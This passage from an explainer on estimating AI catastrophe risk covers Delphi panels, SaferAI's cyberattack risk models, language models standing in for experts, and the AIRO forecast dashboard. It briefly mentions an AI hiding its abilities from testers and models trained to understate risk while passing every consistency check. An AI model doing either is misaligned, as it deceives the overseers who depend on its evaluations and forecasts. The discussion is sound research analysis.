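The difference between means and medians alone could explain the factor of 1.4. It does not explain why the Delphi estimate is so high even though its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times that of the LEAP event. The other kinds of harm and the accumulated losses seem the most likely reasons, because they change what the experts were estimating. Researchers could test this by giving one panel both questions and asking each person which kind of harm they had in mind.

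### Does feedback correct people or make them conform?

Delphi feedback is meant to help experts learn from one another without deferring to the most senior person in the room. Comments from the MIT study show that some experts did learn from others. One raised their estimates for competition between developers after reading how it could lead to other disasters, and another raised their rating of how vulnerable schools are. Others refused to change their answers, including one who wrote that every group was highly vulnerable to false information even if this was "not consensus".

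Saeri and colleagues selected these comments as examples, so they do not show how often people changed their minds. The paper gives no figures for how far the estimates moved between rounds, although the data are public. Even large changes would not show whether experts had found better reasons or simply moved towards the group.

Experiments on questions with known answers provide better evidence. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate individual judgements in 12 comparisons, less accurate in two, and about the same in two.

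One explanation is that people who know less change their answers more. Suppose the true value is 10, and three people answer 12, 40 and 50, for an average of 34. If the first person is confident and stays at 12 while the others move halfway to the average, the new answers are 12, 37 and 42, and the average falls to about 30, which is closer to the true value. But if the first answers were 40, 45 and 50, the group would converge on 45 and nobody would discover the error. Feedback can reduce individual mistakes when someone on the panel knows better, but it cannot remove a bias that everyone shares.

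Sharing answers can also spread mistakes. In *Judgment Change during Delphi-like Procedures* (2005), Rowe, Wright and McColl found that accuracy improved when people saw others' answers or reasons, but not when they answered again without seeing either. They also found that people in the minority tended strongly to move toward the majority's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened whether people saw only the answers or the reasons as well.

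In an earlier study of priorities for teacher education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant falsely told participants that their group had rated a low-rated goal highly. The participants then rated it well above average. The question had no correct answer, so the result shows conformity but not a loss of accuracy. Fred Woudenberg concluded in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) that groups reach consensus mainly because of pressure to conform, and that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods. Rowe and Wright's later review rates Delphi's accuracy more favourably but does not rule out pressure to conform.

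The MIT study had some protection against conformity. Participants were anonymous, could read the reasons for other answers, and kept their own answers by default. But they also saw charts of the group's answers and AI-generated summaries of the comments. A misleading summary could have influenced everyone who read it. At least one expert quoted a summary to argue against it.

Researchers could measure the effect by showing a random half of the panel only the reasons and the other half both the reasons and the numbers. But for AI catastrophe, nobody can check which half ends up closer to the truth. Some procedures, such as IDEA, also let experts discuss their reasons before they revise their estimates.

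### Why agreement is not confidence

The first published Delphi experiment shows that agreement among experts can be misleading. In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND described asking seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American munitions production by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth round they ranged from 167 to 360, but nobody has been able to check whether the true number lies in that range.

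Agreement can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland over several rounds. When the students saw one another's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

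*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecasts each accounted for about half of the total variance in LEAP's early surveys. If every expert moved to the same central estimate but stayed equally unsure, the variance would fall by about half. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread, would fall by only about 29%.

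A panel can also appear to move toward agreement because some members leave. In the MIT study, 21% of the experts did not complete all three rounds. If those with unusual views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would be more alike even if nobody had changed their mind.

Saeri and colleagues did not claim a consensus on the chance of catastrophe. They formally tested for consensus only in ratings of who was vulnerable and who was responsible. The test required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. On severity, they found that experts still disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. An IPCC author would grade agreement on that question as low and the evidence as limited, and a fourth round could have improved only the grade for agreement.

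## A causal model of AI-assisted cyberattacks: carrying uncertainty through to the result

The MIT and LEAP panels asked experts for the overall chance of a catastrophe. An analyst can also ask narrower questions about its causes and have a computer combine the answers. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and its co-authors published nine models of this kind. The models estimate the yearly cost of ordinary cyberattacks when the attackers use AI, not the risk of extinction or global catastrophe, but they are relevant here because they carry uncertainty through every step to the final number.

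They also use Bayesian networks, which Beard and colleagues rated High for handling uncertainty before anyone had applied one directly to existential risk.

### From a single attack to a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split each into four factors:

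yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is $20 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate to 3%, and the damage per success to $250,000. The yearly loss becomes $54 million, which is 2.7 times as large, although no single factor has grown by more than half.

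An attack has to get through several stages, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each one. The team first estimated every factor for attackers without AI, using industry and government data, and had a specialist review each model.

To connect an AI's test results to what attackers could do with that AI, they then used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, they asked what value a factor would take if that were the hardest task the AI could solve. The answers link test scores to each factor, so a user can enter a new AI's score without convening a new panel. This stops working once AI systems solve every task, because further progress no longer changes the score.

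### Fault trees, Bayesian networks and common causes

Engineers have used fault trees on a large scale since a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes. An "and" gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an "or" gate means that one is enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can also use the tree to find the smallest combinations of faults that would cause the failure, which helps them decide what to fix first.

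The usual calculation multiplies the probabilities below an "and" gate, which is correct only if the causes are independent. A Bayesian network does not require that assumption. Its nodes are events or quantities, its arrows show which nodes depend on which, and each node has probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

Take a network with three nodes:

- **The attacker is highly skilled:** 20%
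- **The first defence fails:** 80% against a skilled attacker, 10% against anyone else
- **The second defence fails:** also 80% or 10%

Each defence has an overall failure rate of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. An analyst who treats the two as independent would put the chance that both fail at 24% × 24%, or 5.8%. The network considers each type of attacker separately:

0.2 × 80% × 80% + 0.8 × 10% × 10% = 13.6%

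| | Independent branches | Network with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both defences fail | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| At least one of the two fails | 42% | 34% |
| Five such defences all fail | 0.08% | 6.6% |

Assuming independence understates the danger by a factor of 2.4 with two defences and about 80 with five. At an "or" gate, the same assumption overstates the danger, because a common cause makes it less likely that at least one defence fails. An analyst can add a common cause to a fault tree too, but has to notice it first.

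The network can also be used to update probabilities on new evidence. If the first defence fails, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance that the second defence will fail rises from 24% to 57%.

In the SaferAI models, the AI's test score is a common cause that affects many factors. The team also asked experts to judge each stage assuming the attack had got past the previous one. A careful expert would therefore answer 57% for the second defence in the example. But as with Carlsmith's later premises, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

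The models leave out other connections. An attack that usually works will probably attract more attackers, but in the models the number of attackers does not depend on the success rate. If the two rise together, treating them as independent underestimates the average loss, as in the earlier example of a disaster with two linked steps.

### Asking for a range and the confidence in it

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team collected the estimates using the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts study the material and answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again in private before analysts combine the results. The experts do not have to reach a consensus.

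For every estimate, the expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value?

Asking for the two ends first should make experts think about why the value might be very low or very high before they settle on a number that could anchor them. The last question is meant to reduce the overconfidence described earlier by letting experts judge their own range instead of giving one for a fixed level of confidence.

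If an expert gives a range of 10% to 40%, a best guess of 20% and 70% confidence in the range, the analyst fits a curve that peaks near 20% and has 70% of its probability between 10% and 40%. The same range with 95% confidence would give a much narrower curve.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the curves. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the yearly loss. Taking all the values from one expert avoids a problem in Froolow's simulation, which mixed different people's answers into combinations that nobody believed. The final distribution reflects the disagreement between experts and each expert's uncertainty.

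The SaferAI simulation produces a distribution of the average yearly loss, not of the loss in a particular year. Suppose an expert is certain that there is a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million, so every run would return that figure, although no year would cost $100 million. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell ranked ways of treating uncertainty from level 0 to level 5. Touzet and colleagues explain that level 5 separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge by drawing a family of curves, each showing the probability of different amounts of harm. The SaferAI simulation shows only the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

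### What the experts' ranges revealed

The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds separated by an online discussion that superforecasters led. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round.

Murray and colleagues could not measure calibration because nobody knows the true values, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A correlation as low as 0.08 could be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't would also have good reason to give a narrow range far from the average.

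Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The spread for quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This suggests that the test scores are a weaker guide to how many people will attack and how much harm they will do than to whether a given stage will succeed.

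The average simulated loss was higher than the loss in at least three quarters of the runs, so a small share of runs with very large losses raised it substantially. The median would not have reflected the size of those losses.

Written answers also exposed some odd judgements. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability.

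The team also tested whether a reviewer would catch false numbers. They altered three of a model's twelve probabilities and warned a specialist that it might contain false figures. The specialist objected to all three, though not always strongly. In one case, the team had raised the most likely value from 50% to 85%, and the specialist called the range "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer who had not been warned might stay closer to the number shown, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model could anchor them.

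### Language models as stand-in experts

Estimating a single scenario can take human experts weeks or months, so for the other eight the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told it to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the human experts' answers.

The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% too low, the total is only about 3% of what it should be. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's estimate.

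The language model's answers were also closer together, and its ranges for total risk were narrower, especially at high levels of AI ability. A prompt in the methods paper even included the warning "Historically you have been overconfident." The five invented specialists share one set of training data, so they are not independent and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Narrow ranges can also change the average. For quantities, the team used a curve whose average is:

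(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI the damage from an attack is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $30 million. The average is $6.5 million. If a language model estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $3 million, but gives a range of only $2 million to $4 million, the average drops to $3 million. The published results show a similar effect. With the best AI available in autumn 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven scenarios but fell in two: espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. The language model predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and it often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from ranges that left out uncertainty.

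In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers. The models played panels of invented experts and predicted how well AI systems had done on three security tests, given the results of other systems. The two leading models were typically wrong by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, but the ranges their panels called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. The models were much better at giving a best guess than at showing how far off it might be. On one of the tests, the largest errors came when a system had outperformed all the others the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate, as anyone estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe must.

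Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study. They found a systematic gap between human and AI answers, which they traced to an ambiguity about what respondents should take as given. After they clarified the question, the estimates were consistent. Some of the difference in the original study may therefore reflect different interpretations of the questions rather than different judgments about the risk.

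### What the detailed models leave out

Some of the strongest criticism of such models comes from people who build them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote, draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

They note that models built from selected scenarios may only give a lower bound on the risk, because nobody can model every scenario. The SaferAI team chose theirs partly because similar attacks had happened before, which made new kinds of attack less likely to be included. Routes can also be missing within a scenario. If an attacker has two independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A third such route that the modeller did not think of would raise it to 27%. Modellers can add a "leak" term for missing routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

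However, the SaferAI totals are not a reliable lower bound on actual losses. The team also left out how defenders might respond to AI and assumed that every attacker could get past an AI company's safeguards. Both choices push the estimates up.

The data are sparse because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Different sources also give very different values for the same statistic. Estimating what attackers could do without AI will become harder as more of them use it routinely.

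With so little data, the starting assumptions have a large influence on the result. The curve used for quantities ends at a maximum value, so the simulation cannot produce damage above it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare but extreme losses need a separate model.

Assuming that errors are independent can also make the estimated range too narrow. To model the links between ten factors, an analyst has to estimate a correlation for each of 45 pairs. Most modellers avoid this by assuming independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. The SaferAI simulation draws each factor separately from the chosen expert's curves. But an expert who overestimates how well test scores predict real attacks will make related errors in many factors. If ten factors were equally uncertain and the correlation between their errors were 0.2, the correct range would be about 1.7 times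 as wide, in orders of magnitude, as the range from a simulation with independent errors.

Splitting a scenario into smaller parts does not necessarily help. Experts find narrow questions easier, but each may imagine a different kind of attack, so their combined answers may describe one that could not happen. Workshop participants warned that added detail can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, and Touzet and colleagues note that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones. A useful check would be to ask the same experts for the total loss directly and compare the two estimates. A similar comparison in Froolow's survey revealed a tenfold gap.

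Researchers can't test a model of catastrophe against past catastrophes, but they can test parts of it, for instance by measuring how much AI helps novices with a task. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may produce different estimates of the total loss but the same ranking of safety measures, and a decision may require only the ranking. The SaferAI team advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

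### What a model of extinction would need

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Applying it to extinction would require several changes.

The result would have to be a probability instead of an average loss. Cyberattacks happen thousands of times a year, so their costs can be added up, but extinction can happen only once. If *n* independent attempts each have a probability *p* of causing it, the chance that at least one does is:

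1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The damage factor would also have to become the probability that the harm reaches the chosen threshold, which Baum noted is a separate subject with its own experts. An example from biorisk shows how greatly this probability can change the result. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median biology or biosecurity expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gain several specified abilities. An epidemic that kills 10% of all people would be about 8,000 times as deadly. If one in ten of the smaller epidemics grew that large, the 1.5% estimate would imply a yearly risk of 0.15%, and if one in 10,000 did, it would imply 0.00015%. The experts' answers do not indicate which figure is more accurate, and estimating the risk of extinction would require a further step.

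Responses to the danger would also matter more. Governments and companies would react to a growing disaster, and their actions would affect what happened next. An ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent this feedback loop, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started. Modellers can get around this by repeating the nodes for each month or year, but they then need many more probabilities.

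Disasters in which people lose control of AI have no pre-AI rate to start from, and test scores become doubtful because an AI might hide its abilities or testers might fail to bring them out. Either problem would make the estimates too low in every part of the model at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to matter more than any other number in a model that includes it. Using language models as experts also introduces circularity, because they belong to the class of systems whose danger they are judging.

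In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, but did not put numbers on it. Anyone who filled it in today would have to rely on personal judgement for nearly every number, as Carlsmith did. A simulation could then show which judgements affect the result most, but the range it produced would be no better supported than those judgements.

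## Catastrophe forecasts made by language models

The SaferAI team used a language model to stand in for experts on narrow questions about cyberattacks. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking language models directly for the probability of a global catastrophe. It publishes the answers on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO).

### Four models and a median

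In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. The institute allows only one model per family. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

AIRO runs weekly. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four answers is halfway between the middle two. These were the medians on 10 September 2026 for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of all people:

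| Cause | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Anything, including AI | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models also forecast whether AI will help disempower humanity, and how much total harm smaller incidents, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics, will cause. The thresholds for those incidents combine deaths with other damage, so 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion in losses.

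In a column published that October, Harford gives a later reading of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure had been 6% at the launch, but replacing a single model could lower it this much without any new evidence that the world had become safer. The 6% was the median of four answers, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two answers must have averaged 6%, so both were between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced one of those two, the median would drop to between 3% and 4.5%.

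### Why four similar models may understate the uncertainty

AIRO does better than a bare figure like Hubinger's on the first of the three tests, because readers can compare the models' answers. But the launch announcement gives no range around any single model's probability, so readers have to judge the estimate's uncertainty mainly from the spread between models.

That spread may be too narrow. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and the models then search the same news. An error that all four share moves their answers in the same direction, so it doesn't widen the spread. The table shows what happens if each model is typically wrong by 10 units, such as percentage points.

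| Correlation between the models' errors | Typical spread between models | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.2 |

As the correlation rises, the models agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. Using the spread to measure error would overestimate the error in the first row and greatly underestimate it in the last.

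Researchers have tried to measure this correlation on questions with known answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. However, this figure exaggerates the similarity. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so any two forecasters' errors have the outcome in common. Suppose two people pick their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half the questions turn out to be yes. The correlation between their errors would be:

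0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8

Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions. They rely on an exact rule for squared errors:

error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

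If two models give 60% and 80% to an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their average of 70%, and 0.1 squared is 0.01, so the rule gives 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which is the squared error of 70%. If both models had given 70%, the second forecast would not have reduced the error.

In the experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five models, but its forecasts differed more from the others. Leaving it out of the best team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. AIRO selects its models for general ability, not for how much they differ, and at launch this produced a panel of models from only two companies.

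The models may also repeat what people have already published. Hadshar reports that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave medians of 0.35%, 5% and 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, using the same 10% threshold. AIRO's launch figures of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are very close to these medians. For 2050 and 2100, they are much closer to the medians than to the 2% and 5% that the institute's expert panel gave in 2026. The models could have found the older figures in their training data or on the web, or reached similar numbers by their own reasoning, and we can't tell which from the match alone. If they copied the figures, their agreement with the experts is not independent support for either estimate.

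### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also examines how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later, and the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed that the score would be at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one in four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

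The forecasts for the upper and lower halves of possible scores must average out to the overall figure of 0.47%. If the 75th percentile roughly represents the upper half, the forecast for the lower half should be about 0.27%, or 0.58 times the overall figure. Readers can use this to check the models' answers for slower progress. As with the expert panel's scenarios, the factor of 1.42 doesn't show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. The forecasts were also based on different scores, because each model used its own 75th percentile.

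### The case for trusting the models

The main argument for AIRO is that AI systems have become good forecasters. The institute tests them on ForecastBench, which combines "dataset" questions, generated by computer from records such as share prices, with "market" questions from forecasting platforms. Because the answers are not yet known, a system can't have seen them in training.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adds that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident they could beat AI systems. Another system, described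 in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 harder questions. But combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, which means its forecasts contained information that traders had missed.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would compare with language models on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasting, criticizes this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

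Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much this helps, using an index on which someone who always answers 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
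| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models lacked the search tools that AIRO's models have, so 51.5 is probably too low for AIRO. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the market prices, did improve on those prices. But 442 of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested were significantly worse than the market price. An AI catastrophe has no reliable market price. The nearest substitute is published estimates, which is another reason to suspect that the models rely on them.

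The institute named Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as the developers whose systems reached parity on ForecastBench, while AIRO's four models come from other companies. Cassi's system breaks questions into parts, filters the evidence and combines several models, so its record alone does not show how well AIRO would perform.

Tests on past questions need even more caution. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on 254 questions that were already settled. Leading commercial models appeared 35.8% more accurate than small ones. The gap shrank to 8.9% when Douven kept only questions settled after all the models' training had ended, because some models had probably learned the answers to the older questions.

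Even a perfect record on ForecastBench would not show that a model can answer AIRO's questions accurately. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI does best where data are plentiful and struggles where they are sparse. No data series includes an AI catastrophe, and most of AIRO's forecasts cannot be scored for decades.

AIRO's questions about smaller incidents offer a partial solution. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses of life or money, which might reveal something about larger risks. If the models repeatedly overestimate deaths from AI incidents, observers will find out within a few years. But accurate forecasts of incidents that kill thousands would not show that the models can judge how likely an incident is to grow until it kills 800 million.

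### Checks that need no outcome

Researchers can check a language model's forecasts for some mistakes before the outcome is known. For example, a model might give a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. Someone could sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the candidate wins and the other paying $1 if the candidate doesn't. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened. The guaranteed profit of 20 cents measures how badly the forecasts break the laws of probability.

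In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (ICLR 2025), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into ten automatic checks. One tests whether a forecast stays the same when the question is reworded. Others test whether the probabilities given to an event and its opposite add up to 100%, or whether an event is rated at least as probable as anything that implies it. By the same logic, a catastrophe by 2050 must be at least as probable as one by 2030.

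Paleka and colleagues found that systems with more consistent answers also tended to be more accurate. For some checks, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.9, but other checks were of little use for predicting accuracy. They also built a system that adjusted its forecasts to pass particular checks. It did better on those checks, but not on others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate.

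Newer models still fail such checks. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Opus 5, about the next day's share prices. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for the least. They then added irrelevant remarks to GPT-OSS-120B's prompts. A note that the user's phone battery was at 70% and a note about having coffee each made its answers less consistent. The largest effects came from expressions of optimism and from an admittedly uninformed guess of 70%.

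Repeating the same question barely reduced the inconsistency, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. A model can therefore give very stable answers that are still inconsistent with one another. Putting all 14 related questions in one request removed almost all the inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents, more than three times the figure for the next day.

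Consistency and accuracy can improve together. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and revise them. This cut consistency violations by 82% to 90% and forecasting error by 9.3%. When they asked a model without this training to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every violation but increased the error by 4%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast better improved most kinds of consistency but made one measure of conflict between forecasts for an event and its opposite 46% worse.

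AIRO's launch medians pass the two consistency checks that the table allows. They rise with the time horizon, and the risk from AI is never higher than the risk from all causes. Both would still be true if every figure were a hundred times smaller, because consistency checks can't detect an error that affects all the answers in the same way, such as a false belief about how easily AI could kill people.

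Consistency checks cannot show whether a consistent set of forecasts is plausible. AIRO's figures imply an AI risk of 0.01% in the first year, then an average of about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year until 2050 and 0.14% a year after that. The 14-fold jump after the first year is consistent with the laws of probability, but anyone relying on the forecasts should want to know the reason for it.

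Asking the models the "1 in X" version of the question, which sharply lowered the public's estimates, would be a valuable further check. The institute could test hundreds of wordings on them at little cost, which is hardly possible with a human panel. If the answers varied a lot with the wording, the published figure would need a much wider range.

### AI companies' models as judges of AI

AIRO's launch forecasts came entirely from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which profit from AI. These companies decide how to train their models to talk about AI risk. A low estimate could help them avoid regulation, while a high one could make their technology seem powerful or their safety work seem necessary. Training a model to sound balanced might also pull its answers towards moderate numbers, even if the company doesn't intend to influence forecasts.

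The launch figures do not suggest that the models understate the danger of AI relative to human experts. The models' median forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 is three times that of the experts on the institute's panel. Subtracting the AI median from the median for all causes leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. This only approximates the risk from other causes, but the two groups seem to differ mainly about AI. The comparison cannot rule out bias in the models, because the experts may be wrong too.

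The models' forecasts also do not simply match their makers' public views. Anthropic's Opus 5 produced the lowest of the four forecasts for 2050, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 25%.

The conflict of interest would become more serious if governments used such forecasts to decide when to restrict AI. Companies would then have a reason to train their models to give low estimates, and a model trained to do so consistently would pass every check described above. Adding models from other developers, including some whose training outsiders can inspect, would make the panel more diverse and harder to manipulate, but it would not remove biases that all the models learned from the same human writing.
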